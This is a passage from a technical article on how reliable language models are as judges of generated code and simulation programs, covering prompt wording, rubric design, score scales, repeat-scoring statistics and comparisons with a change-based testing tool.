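| A comparison of required and actual behaviour | 85.4 | 68.9 | 90.0 |

When GPT-4o had to explain its verdict and fix any faults, it rejected nearly nine in ten correct HumanEval programs. The prompt required the verdict first, so the written explanation can't have led the model to it. Jin and Chen think a request for explanations and repairs makes a model assume there are faults to find. The checklist and comparison prompts put the analysis before the verdict and don't include a request for a fix.

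The same added requests lowered the rate on HumanEval less for the other two models, from 59 to 53 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 78 to 67 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the three models and three collections, comparing behaviour did better than the plain verdict in seven of nine cases, equally well in one and worse in one. The checklist did better than the plain verdict in seven cases and worse in two, including a drop of 15 points for GPT-4o on MBPP.

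These results don't show that any prompt made the judge more accurate. A judge that always answered yes would have a recognition rate of 100 per cent, so a prompt could raise that rate by making the judge more lenient.

### Adding faulty programs

A later version of the study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), removes that problem by including both a correct program and a faulty one for each task. Jin and Chen tested five models with the first three prompts. The table shows the HumanEval results for two of the models, as percentages.

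| What the prompt asks for | GPT-4o: false rejections | GPT-4o: false acceptances | Claude Sonnet 4.5: false rejections | Claude Sonnet 4.5: false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 26.2 | 2.4 | 26.2 | 2.4 |
| A verdict and an explanation | 58.5 | 0 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| A verdict, an explanation and a fix | 73.2 | 0 | 36.0 | 0.6 |

The longer prompts made both models stricter. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so GPT-4o judged 164 correct programs and 164 faulty ones. With the longest prompt, it caught four more faulty programs than with the plain verdict but rejected 77 more correct ones. Its accuracy fell from 86 to 63 per cent. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the longest prompt would be better only if fewer than about one program in 20 were correct. That is close to the pass rate in SimBench, but newer models should do much better.

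The effect doesn't hold for every model. When Mistral Small 3.1 was asked to explain its verdict, its false rejections on HumanEval fell from 36 to 31 per cent, but its false acceptances rose from 7 to 15 per cent. Results for the plain verdict also differ between the two papers. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 48 per cent of HumanEval programs in the 2025 paper and 26 per cent in the 2026 one.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the five models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48 per cent, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an example that would fail. In 14 per cent it invented a requirement, in 13 per cent it claimed a boundary error, such as `<` instead of `≤`, and in 12 per cent it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a judge to ignore style would prevent few of these errors.

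If the deduction depends on the type of fault, a judge can correctly reject a program and still take off the wrong number of points. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval program, its explanation described the symptom correctly 98 per cent of the time but named the right type of fault only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Asking the judge for a fix can be useful if someone runs the fixed program. Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the judge's repaired version on the benchmark's tests and some generated ones. If both passed and behaved the same way, the repair was considered unnecessary and the verdict was changed to yes. They also overruled the judge if its repair broke a working program. Across the five models, this cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 55 to 16 per cent, with only small increases in false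 acceptances.

The same check could work for simulations by comparing traces from runs with the same random seed. But it would rule out a valid objection to `CAR_SPEED`, because fixing that fault doesn't change the trace.

The 2026 paper doesn't retest the checklist or the behaviour comparison, and none of its models dates from 2026. No one seems to have published a test of either prompt with newer models on paired correct and faulty programs. The best results from 2025 could therefore still be partly due to leniency.

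### A closer look at the Bash method

The Bash study fills part of that gap by comparing a judge's verdicts on model-written scripts for 150 tasks with what happened when the scripts ran. When the judge described the code before judging it, its accuracy was up to 8 per cent better than ICE-Score's. Translating the script into pseudocode, a plain outline of its logic, did slightly worse, and combining the two methods often helped a little.

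The judge's feedback also helped models repair their scripts. It was compared with the model's own review nine times, across three models and three sets of 50 tasks. The judge's feedback led to more working scripts in six comparisons, fewer in two and the same number in one. Some of the differences were only one script.

The published example shows how the method can go wrong. The user asks for a script that finds which group owns the most files under `/home`. The judge's list of required functions begins with checking that `/home` exists, which the user never asked for. The script includes that check, so the judge accepts it, but a correct script without the check might have failed. The script also prints a message if there are no files, which isn't on the judge's list. The judge still reports a match, though a strict comparison in both directions would have flagged the extra message. The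 user can catch invented requirements by reading the judge's list before the judge applies it.

### PCASim's six criteria

A detailed rubric can still measure the wrong things. In PCASim, which generates dangerous traffic situations, Zhang and colleagues have GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 score each criterion from 0 to 5. The weighted total is out of 100.

| Criterion | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
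| Semantic fidelity | 25% | Match with the description, including the vehicles, their positions and their behaviour |
| Executable validity | 20% | Whether the code is grammatical and can run |
| Behavioural richness | 20% | Detailed behaviour instead of vague or default actions |
| Structural completeness | 15% | Whether the sections for the road, starting positions and behaviour are all there |
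| Modularity and maintainability | 15% | Reusable code, clear names and no hard-coded logic |
| Voting centrality | 5% | Closeness to other versions generated from the same description |

Of PCASim's criteria, only semantic fidelity directly measures how well the code matches its description. A program that matches poorly can score higher than one that matches perfectly. A program that gets 2 out of 5 for fidelity and full marks for everything else scores 85, while a perfectly faithful program that gets 2 for both richness and maintainability and full marks for the rest scores 79.

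Richness can conflict with fidelity. If the description asks for a car that keeps to its lane at a steady speed, a default behaviour may be right, but the richness criterion favours something more elaborate. Voting centrality measures how consistent the generating model is, but similar programs can all share the same mistake. Voting centrality is also worth only five points, so it can't account for all of the nine-point drop that occurred when Zhang and colleagues removed the vote.

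Two of the other criteria don't need a language model. Running the program shows whether it runs, and a simple search can confirm that the three sections are there.

The rubric makes more sense for its original purpose of comparing models that generate varied traffic scenes. A user who wants to know whether one program matches its description should look at the fidelity score on its own. Even that score combines different kinds of error, so a 3 could mean that a vehicle is missing, or that all the vehicles are there but one is in the wrong place.

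### Writing criteria for a match

Each criterion should cover one checkable fact. "The pedestrian behaves correctly" covers a direction, a speed and a trigger, so a judge that finds one of them wrong has to decide how much it matters. "The pedestrian starts when the car is 15 m away" needs only a yes or no. Narrow criteria also make a judge less likely to deduct points twice for the same fault.

*The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to software design documents. Each criterion covers one property, so that a defect lowers only one rating. A major defect normally limits that rating to 3 out of 5, and a 5 requires positive evidence of quality. The judge's overall rating still correlated at 0.89 with the average of the separate ratings, so splitting the score did little to change which documents scored best. But the separate ratings did show where the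 documents were weak. The best model's documents averaged 4.1 for clarity and only 3.0 for correctness. The study has no human ratings to show whether the separate scores or the overall one were more accurate.

The judge should also record whether something is missing, wrong or unrequested, because the user has to add what is missing, correct what is wrong, and decide whether an unrequested part affects the test. The judge has to know the defaults, such as the 10 m in `CrossingBehavior(ego)`, to tell whether something is missing or wrong.

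Style needs its own score. Otherwise, clear names and comments can make up for a wrong distance, and a correct but untidy program can fail. An engineer who has to maintain the program may still want to know about its style.

The prompt should state the weights. Otherwise the judge will apply its own, which may change from one program to the next. It is safer to add up the points in software than to have the judge do it. As Jin and Chen suggest, the judge should also support each objection by quoting the part of the description that the program violates and giving a concrete case where it does so. This makes it harder to object to something the user never asked for.

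Criteria should be worded positively, so that "met" always means the program is right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives an example from a test of medical chatbots. One criterion is met only if the answer does *not* ask the user for more information. Two of the five judges marked it as met for an answer that contained only questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the answer should fail and then gave the opposite verdict. For a simulation, "the pedestrian waits until the car is 15 m away" is a safer criterion than "the pedestrian does not start too early".

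A rubric for the pedestrian program could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The road looks wet in every run | 2 | Missing |
| The car is doing 10 m/s when the pedestrian starts | 2 | Met |
| The pedestrian starts when the car is 15 m away | 3 | Wrong (10 m) |
| Anything the program adds leaves the test unaffected | 2 | Met |
| Changing a named setting changes the simulation | 1 | Wrong (`CAR_SPEED`) |

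The program scores 4 out of 10. The user chooses the weights, and here the distance counts most because it determines how dangerous the scene is. A program whose only fault is the wrong distance would still score 7, so the user should also require every program to meet the first three criteria, whatever its total.

### Clearer criteria and human judgment

If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. Han and Kim tested whether rewriting such criteria helps. They split existing rubrics into 75 smaller criteria and had five models from three companies apply them to news summaries, medical conversations and other dialogue. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the criteria that caused the most disagreement. The rewriting did not use human ratings, so Han and Kim could use them to test the result.

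For the summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement with human experts, measured as a rank correlation, stayed at about 0.50. For the other two kinds of text, neither measure clearly improved.

Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria didn't help by itself. Agreement with experts went from 0.50 to 0.48 on the summaries, which could be chance, and didn't change on the other texts. This is the most direct test of whether separate criteria make a judge more accurate, although the result may not carry over to code. Giving each criterion its own prompt may also matter. Han and Kim cite research on essay scoring and instruction following in which separate prompts tended to improve agreement with people, while more complex rubrics reduced it.

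The rewriting probably failed to bring the judges closer to people because the model had no information about which reading the experts intended. Suppose five judges disagree about whether "wet road" includes grip, and the experts meant only the road's appearance. If a rewritten criterion included grip, the judges could all agree and still wrongly reject every program that changes only the appearance. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and human ratings or the original instructions to settle what those criteria mean.

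Their results also give some reason to doubt that a judge should always write its analysis first. In the official grading prompt for the medical conversations, the explanation comes before the verdict, yet this prompt matched physicians' verdicts less well than the original rubric did. The two prompts differ in other ways, so the order may not be the cause.

### The choice of scale

Even with the same criteria, the range of the scale can affect the score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. On 175 programming tasks, the average was 85.1 with a scale of 0 to 5, 82.9 with 0 to 10, 84.1 with 0 to 100 and 81.3 with 0 to 1,000. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0–10, the scores of 8 per cent of the programs changed by more than ten points. Some of those changes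 may be normal variation between repeated runs, but a user with a pass mark of 80 could still accept different programs depending on the scale.

Unusual scales had much larger effects. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave a 7 to more than half of the answers in the study, apparently because it tends to give round numbers. A 7 on that scale converts to 80 out of 100. The converted scores for 94 per cent of the programming answers differed by more than ten points from those on the 0–5 scale. This fell to 29 per cent when the prompt included an instruction to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer. Listing the permitted scores helped much less.

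Nobody is likely to judge simulations on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, but the remedy is easy to apply to any scale. The prompt can state that a program that meets every requirement gets full marks, even if the judge would have written it differently. Kim and colleagues didn't test scoring with a rubric, where the effect may be smaller. With yes/no criteria and fixed weights, the judge doesn't have to choose a number.

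## What repeated scoring can and cannot show

Even with a clear rubric and a sensible scale, a judge may give a program 7 points on one call and 8 on the next. This variance is easy to measure because it takes only more calls to the judge, with no expert or reference program. Repeated scoring shows how much of a score is due to chance, but not whether the score is right, since a judge can give the same wrong score every time.

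### Running the test

The user first holds constant everything that could affect the score: the prompt, the rubric, the manual excerpt, the temperature and the exact version of the model. Providers sometimes replace the model behind a general name, so a dated version is safer. The judge then scores each program *k* times, each in a new call that doesn't include its earlier answers. The user keeps every score, not just the average.

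Stored replies can make judges look more consistent than they are. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores and other judgments of chatbot answers. The service relaying the requests was saving replies, so at first 99.8 per cent of the repeats were exact copies. Anand discovered this because the logs included an identifier for every response. Some reasoning models also returned empty replies, because the length limit left room for a score but not for the reasoning before it. The user should therefore count missing scores too.

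Scoring the same program again can show whether the judge is inconsistent. If a model writes a new program for the same description, the score can also change because the program is different. An average over new generations, such as PCASim's over five runs, combines both effects. To separate them, the user needs several programs for the same description and several scores for each.

### Two small batches

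Suppose a judge gives each of eight programs three scores out of 10. Programs A to D, the mixed batch, range from poor to excellent. Programs E to H, the close batch, are all fairly good.

| Batch | Program | Scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | A | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixed | B | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Mixed | C | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Mixed | D | 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Close | E | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 |
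| Close | F | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Close | G | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Close | H | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 1 |

The variance is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by *k* − 1. The within-program standard deviation, a typical distance between a score and that program's own average, is:

*s* = √(average of the variances)

Both batches have an average variance of 0.5, so *s* is 0.71 points. Some studies average the programs' standard deviations instead, which gives 0.5 points here. That average is lower than *s* whenever a few programs account for most of the changes.

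A variance of zero for one program doesn't prove that its score is fixed. If the judge gives a program 7 three times out of four and 8 otherwise, three calls will all return 7 in 42 per cent of cases. Pooling the variances of many programs gives a much steadier estimate of how much the judge's scores vary.

The exact-agreement rate is the share of programs that get the same score every time. In both batches it is two out of four, or 50 per cent. The rate falls as the number of repeats, *k*, rises. If a judge gives each program its usual score 90 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of programs will get three identical scores, but only about 35 per cent will get ten identical scores. Rates from studies with different numbers of repeats are therefore hard to compare.

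A judge's agreement with itself can also be high by chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) works through a case in which one of two labels applies 95 per cent of the time. Similarly, a judge that rejected a random 95 per cent of programs each time it scored them would agree with itself 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). This is a real danger on a benchmark like SimBench, where about 95 per cent of the programs fail.

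Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

For scores, *D*ₒ can be the average squared difference between two scores of the same program, and *D*ₑ the average squared difference between any two scores in the batch. For yes/no verdicts, the squared difference is replaced by 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement. Alpha is 1 if the judge always gives the same program the same score, and about 0 if two scores of the same program are no more alike than two scores picked at random. Researchers often treat 0.8 as good and 0.67 as the minimum. *D*ₒ is 1 in both batches, but *D*ₑ is 11.64 in the mixed batch and 1.27 in the close one, so alpha is 0.91 in the mixed batch and 0.21 in the close one.

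The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variance in single scores comes from differences between programs:

*r* = (*M* − *W*) ÷ (*M* + (*k* − 1) × *W*)

*W* is the average variance within programs, and *M* is *k* times the variance of the program means. In the mixed batch, the means 3, 5, 7 and 9 have a variance of 6.67, so *M* is 20 and *r* is 19.5/21, or 0.93. In the close batch, the means have a variance of 0.33, so *M* is 1 and *r* is 0.5/2, or 0.25. Some versions of this statistic also include any overall shift between rounds of scoring, but there should be little or none with fresh calls and a fixed model.

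### Why the correlation can be low when scores hardly move

The scores change by the same amount in both batches, but the intraclass correlation drops from 0.93 to 0.25. The programs in the close batch differ so little that a one-point change is large by comparison. The correlation therefore depends on the batch as much as on the judge, and adding a few empty files to a batch would raise it.

A low correlation still matters to someone who has to choose between similar programs. With a pass mark of 8, D passes and the others fail on all three calls in the mixed batch. In the close batch, F passes once and H passes twice. A judge may reliably tell good programs from bad ones and still be unable to rank two good ones. This limitation will matter more as the generating models improve and more batches look like the close one.

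The close batch also shows how to separate the judge's contribution to the variance from the generator's. Suppose one model wrote all four programs for the same description. The variance of their means is 0.33, of which *W*/*k*, or 0.17, is judge noise that remains after averaging. The other 0.17 comes from differences between the programs, as measured by the judge's scores. If many such programs were generated and each was scored only once, the expected variance would be about 0.67, and the scores alone wouldn't reveal that three-quarters of it came from the judge.

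### What averaging gains

Averaging *k* independent scores divides the repeat variance by *k* and leaves the differences between programs as they are. The correlation for the average is therefore:

*r* for the mean of *k* scores = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In the close batch, the mean of three scores reaches 0.50 and the mean of nine would reach 0.75.

*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) includes results that can be used to check the formula. The researchers asked language models to plan a fleet of asteroid-mining ships. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, judged each plan on 26 true/false criteria written by experts, with a point for each one met. It scored 20 of GPT-5's solutions five times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.748 for a single score. For the mean of five scores, the formula gives 5 × 0.748 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.748), or 0.937, which matches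 the figure reported in the paper.

Their 95 per cent confidence interval for a single score runs from 0.59 to 0.87, even with 100 scores. An estimate from four programs, as in the table above, would be far less certain. All 20 solutions came from one model, so the correlation might have been higher for a more varied set.

For yes/no verdicts, a majority vote replaces the average. If a judge accepts a program on 90 per cent of calls, a majority of three calls will accept it 97 per cent of the time. With a 60 per cent acceptance rate, even a majority of eleven calls will accept it only 75 per cent of the time.

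The number of calls a study recommends depends heavily on its material. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two judges compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, it took 11 calls for the majority to match the 50-call majority with 95 per cent probability. Three calls were enough for the 14 easiest tasks, but even 50 weren't enough for the other 15. When the votes on a simulation program are nearly even, having a person review it is usually a better use of time than calling the judge again.

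### More repeats or more programs

Repeats are much less useful when the goal is a benchmark average. If a judge scores *n* programs *k* times each, and the programs are a sample of the tasks that matter, the error variance of the average is:

error variance = (*b* + *w*/*k*) ÷ *n*

Here *b* is the variance between programs and *w* is the variance between repeated scores of the same program. In Yagubyan's data, 55 per cent of the variance in scores was between items and 45 per cent within them. Scoring each item five times would cut the error variance by 36 per cent, since 0.55 + 0.45/5 = 0.64. Scoring twice as many items once each would cut it by 50 per cent, with two-fifths as many calls to the judge. Even an unlimited number of repeats couldn't cut it by more than 45 per cent.

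Most of the answers in that study were about equally good, averaging 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. Repeats would help even less in a more varied set. At the mixed batch's correlation of 0.93, five repeats would cut the error variance of the average by only about 6 per cent. This calculation leaves out the work of writing the extra programs. If an expert has to write a reference program for each new task, repeats may still take less work.

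The balance also changes when two models attempt the same tasks, because a hard task lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels out. Anand gives a formula for this case:

error variance = *a*/*n* + *c*/*j* + *d*/(*n* × *j*) + *e*/(*n* × *j* × *k*)

There are *n* tasks, *j* judges and *k* repeats. The *a* term reflects models doing better on some tasks than on others, and the *c* term reflects judges favouring some models over others. The *d* term covers combinations of these two effects, and *e* is the variance between repeats. More repeats reduce only the *e* term. More tasks reduce every term except *c*, which shrinks only with more judges.

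On one set of prompts, a single judge needed 153 prompts to be as reliable as two judges with 30. The nine-judge panel behind this result included a deliberately weak judge, and current models disagreed less about which systems were better. With 30 prompts, one run and one judge from the same panel, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5 before the difference was clear.

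When the judges compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one, the *c* term almost disappeared, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Direct comparison can therefore help a user choose between models if the user tries both orders, but it can't establish whether either program matches its description.

### How much judges vary

None of the studies described here re-scored simulation programs. The closest one used plans for asteroid mining, and the others used summaries, chat answers, tables and notes about code changes. Their results vary widely, partly because of the models' age.

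Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each of three open models from 2024 and 2025 three times. The models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source and which of two chat conversations was better. The table gives alpha for both tasks, then percentage accuracy on the summaries.

| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, chat | One run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
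| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61 per cent of conversations. For every model, the majority vote was more accurate than a single run, by one to three points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also found that accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points when they turned sampling off, so that the model always picked the most likely token. They conclude that this makes judges less accurate, but the evidence is weak because the drops are no larger than the usual differences between runs.

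Yagubyan's study used GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025) as judges. When a judge compared the same two answers repeatedly, an average of 13.6 per cent of its choices differed from its majority choice. The median across tasks was only 4 to 6 per cent, so a minority of tasks accounted for most of these reversals. The three coding tasks had some of the highest rates, at 39 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 22 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. The order of the two answers changed at random between calls, which may explain some of the reversals.

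The same judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, so the order of the answers can't explain changes in these scores. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, but these figures understate the judges' consistency because nearly all the answers were good. The within-item standard deviation was 0.6 points, which gives a single score a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so a user with a pass mark of 8 couldn't rely on a single 8 or 9.

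Newer judges can be much more consistent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, rated how well models' answers aligned with human values. At temperature zero, 94 per cent of its scores were identical over three runs, and the intraclass correlation was 0.977. Anand, whose panel included current models, found that language models were more self-consistent than human experts.

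Even a recent model can score inconsistently on some tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a model turn images of tables into web code and revise the result seven times. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model from 2026, scored each version from 0 to 100. At a temperature of zero, three repeated scores were identical in 68.6 per cent of cases.

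Ranking the eight versions of each table was a bigger problem. Kim used Kendall's *W*, which is 1 for identical rankings, to measure whether repeated scoring put the versions in the same order, and got 0.36. If that figure also comes from three runs, it is close to the 0.33 that unrelated rankings would average. The versions of a table were often very similar, as in the close batch. Someone who asks a model to revise a simulation program several times and keeps the version with the highest score faces the same problem.

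### What a temperature of zero changes

At a temperature of zero, a model should give the same score each time. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on commit messages, the short notes programmers write to explain changes to their code. Four models scored 400 messages three times at each of five temperatures. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores for how well a message explained what had changed, out of a maximum of 4.

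| Judge | Temperature 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The models tested date from 2023 to 2025. Lowering the temperature made Qwen2.5 almost perfectly consistent but had little effect on GPT-4, which the researchers could access only through OpenAI's service. At a temperature of 0.25, where GPT-4 was most consistent, only 75.5 per cent of its pairs of scores were identical, though 97 per cent were within a point of each other.

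Yagubyan also found that setting the temperature to zero reduced reversals from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining reversals probably occur because the provider's computers process many requests together, and tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. A fixed random seed doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, but GPT-4o Mini's scores still varied over ten runs.

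For the 11 essay-scoring judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), setting the temperature to 0.7 instead of zero accounted for between 38 and 100 per cent of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the judge. The judges' strictness changed little between the two settings, so lowering the temperature made scores steadier but did not correct harsh or lenient judges.

A low temperature can also hide a judge's uncertainty. If a judge assigns a probability of 51 per cent to a score of 7 and 49 per cent to an 8, it would nearly always return a 7 at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, repeated calls would return both scores and average about 7.5. The user should therefore test the judge at the temperature they plan to use, and should not take an unchanging score at zero as a sign of confidence.

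Zeng and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences. In their example, models with average scores of 3.78 and 3.71 perform about equally well, because the 0.07 gap is small next to GPT-4's standard deviation of 0.24. This is sensible advice for single scores, but 0.24 is the standard deviation for one message, not for an average over many. Their counts of identical and differing pairs imply a pooled standard deviation of at least 0.4. Over 400 messages, repeat variance would then give the difference between two averages a standard error of about 0.03, so the 0.07 gap would probably be more than repeat noise. It could still come from the choice of messages or from the judge giving higher scores to one model's style.

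### Steadily wrong

A judge that gave every program a 7 would be consistent but useless. The problem is harder to notice in real cases. A judge that misreads the default distance in `CrossingBehavior(ego)` may accept the program on every call, and ten identical verdicts would make the user more confident in the mistake.

The effect of repeats on the total error is easy to calculate. If a judge's scores for a program are on average *g* points too high or too low, then:

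average squared error = *g*² + *s*²/*k*

If a judge's scores are 2 points too high on average and have a standard deviation of 0.71, the average squared error is 4.5 for one score and 4.05 for the mean of ten. Averaging ten scores removes nine-tenths of the variance between repeats but only a tenth of the average squared error. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports the same pattern in essay scoring, where repeats made the scores more precise but left them biased.

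*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured the two kinds of error separately. GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people scored the 300 answers from 0 to 100, and two small models from 2024 scored each answer three times using a written rubric.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
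| Correlation with people's average score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average gap from people's score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was the more consistent judge but the less accurate one. The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap between human and model scores. Tiwari used the mean of each judge's three scores for the comparison, but averaging could hardly help because nearly all of them were identical. Larger and newer judges would probably agree with people better, but their consistency alone wouldn't prove that they do.

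A second judge can reveal errors that repeated scoring misses. Dalerci and colleagues found that scores from three different judges were spread two to four times as widely as ten scores from one judge on the same items. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always repeated its own scores, but agreement between the study's two judges, measured by alpha, was only 0.627.

Such differences can be large. Gemini 3 Pro gave ten of GPT-5's asteroid-mining plans an average of 19.75 points out of 26, while GPT-5 itself gave them 10.75. The two judges also disagreed about which of four models had written the best plans. At least one judge must be far from correct, and more calls to either wouldn't show which. Agreement between judges doesn't prove that their scores are correct either, as SimBench's three similar judges showed.

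The wording of the prompt is another source of error that exact repeats can't reveal. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored 20 answers twice and gave each answer the same score both times. This gave a reliability of 1.000, but a bad judge that repeated its scores would have got the same figure. The researchers then had a judge score 210 answers with three wordings of the same instruction. Varying the wording can give an informative reliability figure even when exact repeats don't, although three wordings are too few for a precise one. Yagubyan tried two equivalent prompts, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. For a simulation judge, a few rewordings of the prompt may be a better use of extra calls than many exact repeats.

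The share of matching verdicts can also be used as the judge's confidence, so that nine votes out of ten would mean a 90 per cent chance of being right, but how well this confidence matches accuracy can depend on the number of runs. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested this over 5 to 30 runs with Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models that chose the better of two answers. For most models, confidence matched accuracy best at about ten runs, and with more runs the models tended to become overconfident. This finding is about confidence, so it doesn't mean that ten scores are enough to give a stable average.

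Even with ten runs, a judge's confidence could be far from its accuracy. On pairs of short programs, the average gap was 27 percentage points for Llama 70B but only 4 for Qwen 32B. A user can't tell from the votes alone how large the gap is.

### What to report

Few studies give readers enough information to judge how stable their scores are. Anand examined 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four reported whether the evaluation was run more than once.

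A report on a judge should specify the exact model version, the temperature, the prompt, and the numbers of programs, fresh calls per program and missing scores. It should also specify whether each published score is a single score or an average, and whether new runs also used new programs. The within-program standard deviation should be reported with the scale, because 0.7 points is a larger variation on a 10-point scale than on a 100-point scale. An intraclass correlation or alpha needs a confidence interval and a description of how much the programs differed in quality. If the judge's verdict determines which programs people use, the most useful figure may be the share of programs whose verdict changed between calls.

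For the close batch, a short statement could read:

*One model wrote four programs from the same description. The judge scored each three times in fresh calls, with the same prompt and model version, at a temperature of 1. No scores were missing. The within-program standard deviation was 0.71 on a scale of 0 to 10, and two of the four programs got the same score every time. The intraclass correlation was 0.25 for a single score, but four similar programs are too few for a reliable estimate. At a pass mark of 8, the verdict changed between calls for two of the four. We have not compared the scores with an expert's.*

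## Which errors a judge misses and which it invents

A judge can repeat the same wrong verdict every time, so learning which errors it makes requires comparing its verdicts with known answers. Hardly anyone has done this for generated simulations. The closest test, in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, compares language model judges with Vouch, a library that tests how a generated simulator responds to a change.

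### A loan program that ignores its applicants

One generated program simulates how loan applications are processed. In the records, every applicant takes exactly one day to complete a form. The program reads each applicant's time from the records but ignores it and uses a fixed value of one day. It reproduced every recorded outcome in four runs, and the platform's own check gave it a perfect score. But when the researchers tested what would happen if one applicant finished the form in a second, the program's prediction was a day late. The error also affected other applicants waiting for the same staff.

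`CAR_SPEED` in the pedestrian program has the same fault. It looks as if it controls the simulation but has no effect, and the output doesn't show this until someone changes the value.

Vouch therefore tests the program with a change of its own. Before accepting an answer about one applicant, it might add an hour to the same step for another applicant and run the program again. The second applicant's results must change, and nothing may change before the point where that step matters. The loan program fails because its output stays the same. This test doesn't require the right answer, only a rule for how any correct program would respond to the change.

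Some changes need a more specific test. At certain points in the loan process, an application's route depends on chance. The process description lists the random number behind each recorded decision, so anyone can work out which decisions would switch if the probabilities changed. One question was when a particular application would finish if 30 per cent of cases went one way at a decision and 70 per cent went the other. All six loan programs that Claude models had written on one platform returned 47,253 seconds, which was the time in the records. The correct answer was 207,014 seconds. Vouch caught the error because the new probabilities should also have sent another application down a different route, and none of the six programs rerouted it.

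### What the judges accepted

The main comparison covers 62 programs by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 that simulate loan applications, a pharmacy, manufacturing and a computer cluster. The programs gave 6,352 answers to what-if questions, and 277 (4.4 per cent) were wrong. Requiring each program to reproduce the recorded history cut the wrong answers to 207. Vouch accepted 89 per cent of all the answers, and only five of those were wrong.

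A simpler version of Vouch, which changed inputs in randomly chosen ways, still let through 205 of the 277 wrong answers. It lacked the routing test, and 195 of the 277 were answers to questions about changed routing probabilities.

A judge can avoid errors by accepting very few answers. To compare the judges fairly with Vouch, the researchers went through each judge's verdicts from most to least confident, stopping when the judge had accepted as many answers as Vouch. Not every judge saw every answer.

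| Judge | Answers judged | Wrong among those the judge accepted | Wrong among those Vouch accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, reading the whole program without the question | 6,352 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Haiku, also shown the question and the answer | 2,028 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Haiku, also able to run the program | 679 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Sonnet, shown the question and the answer | 101 | 0% | 0% |

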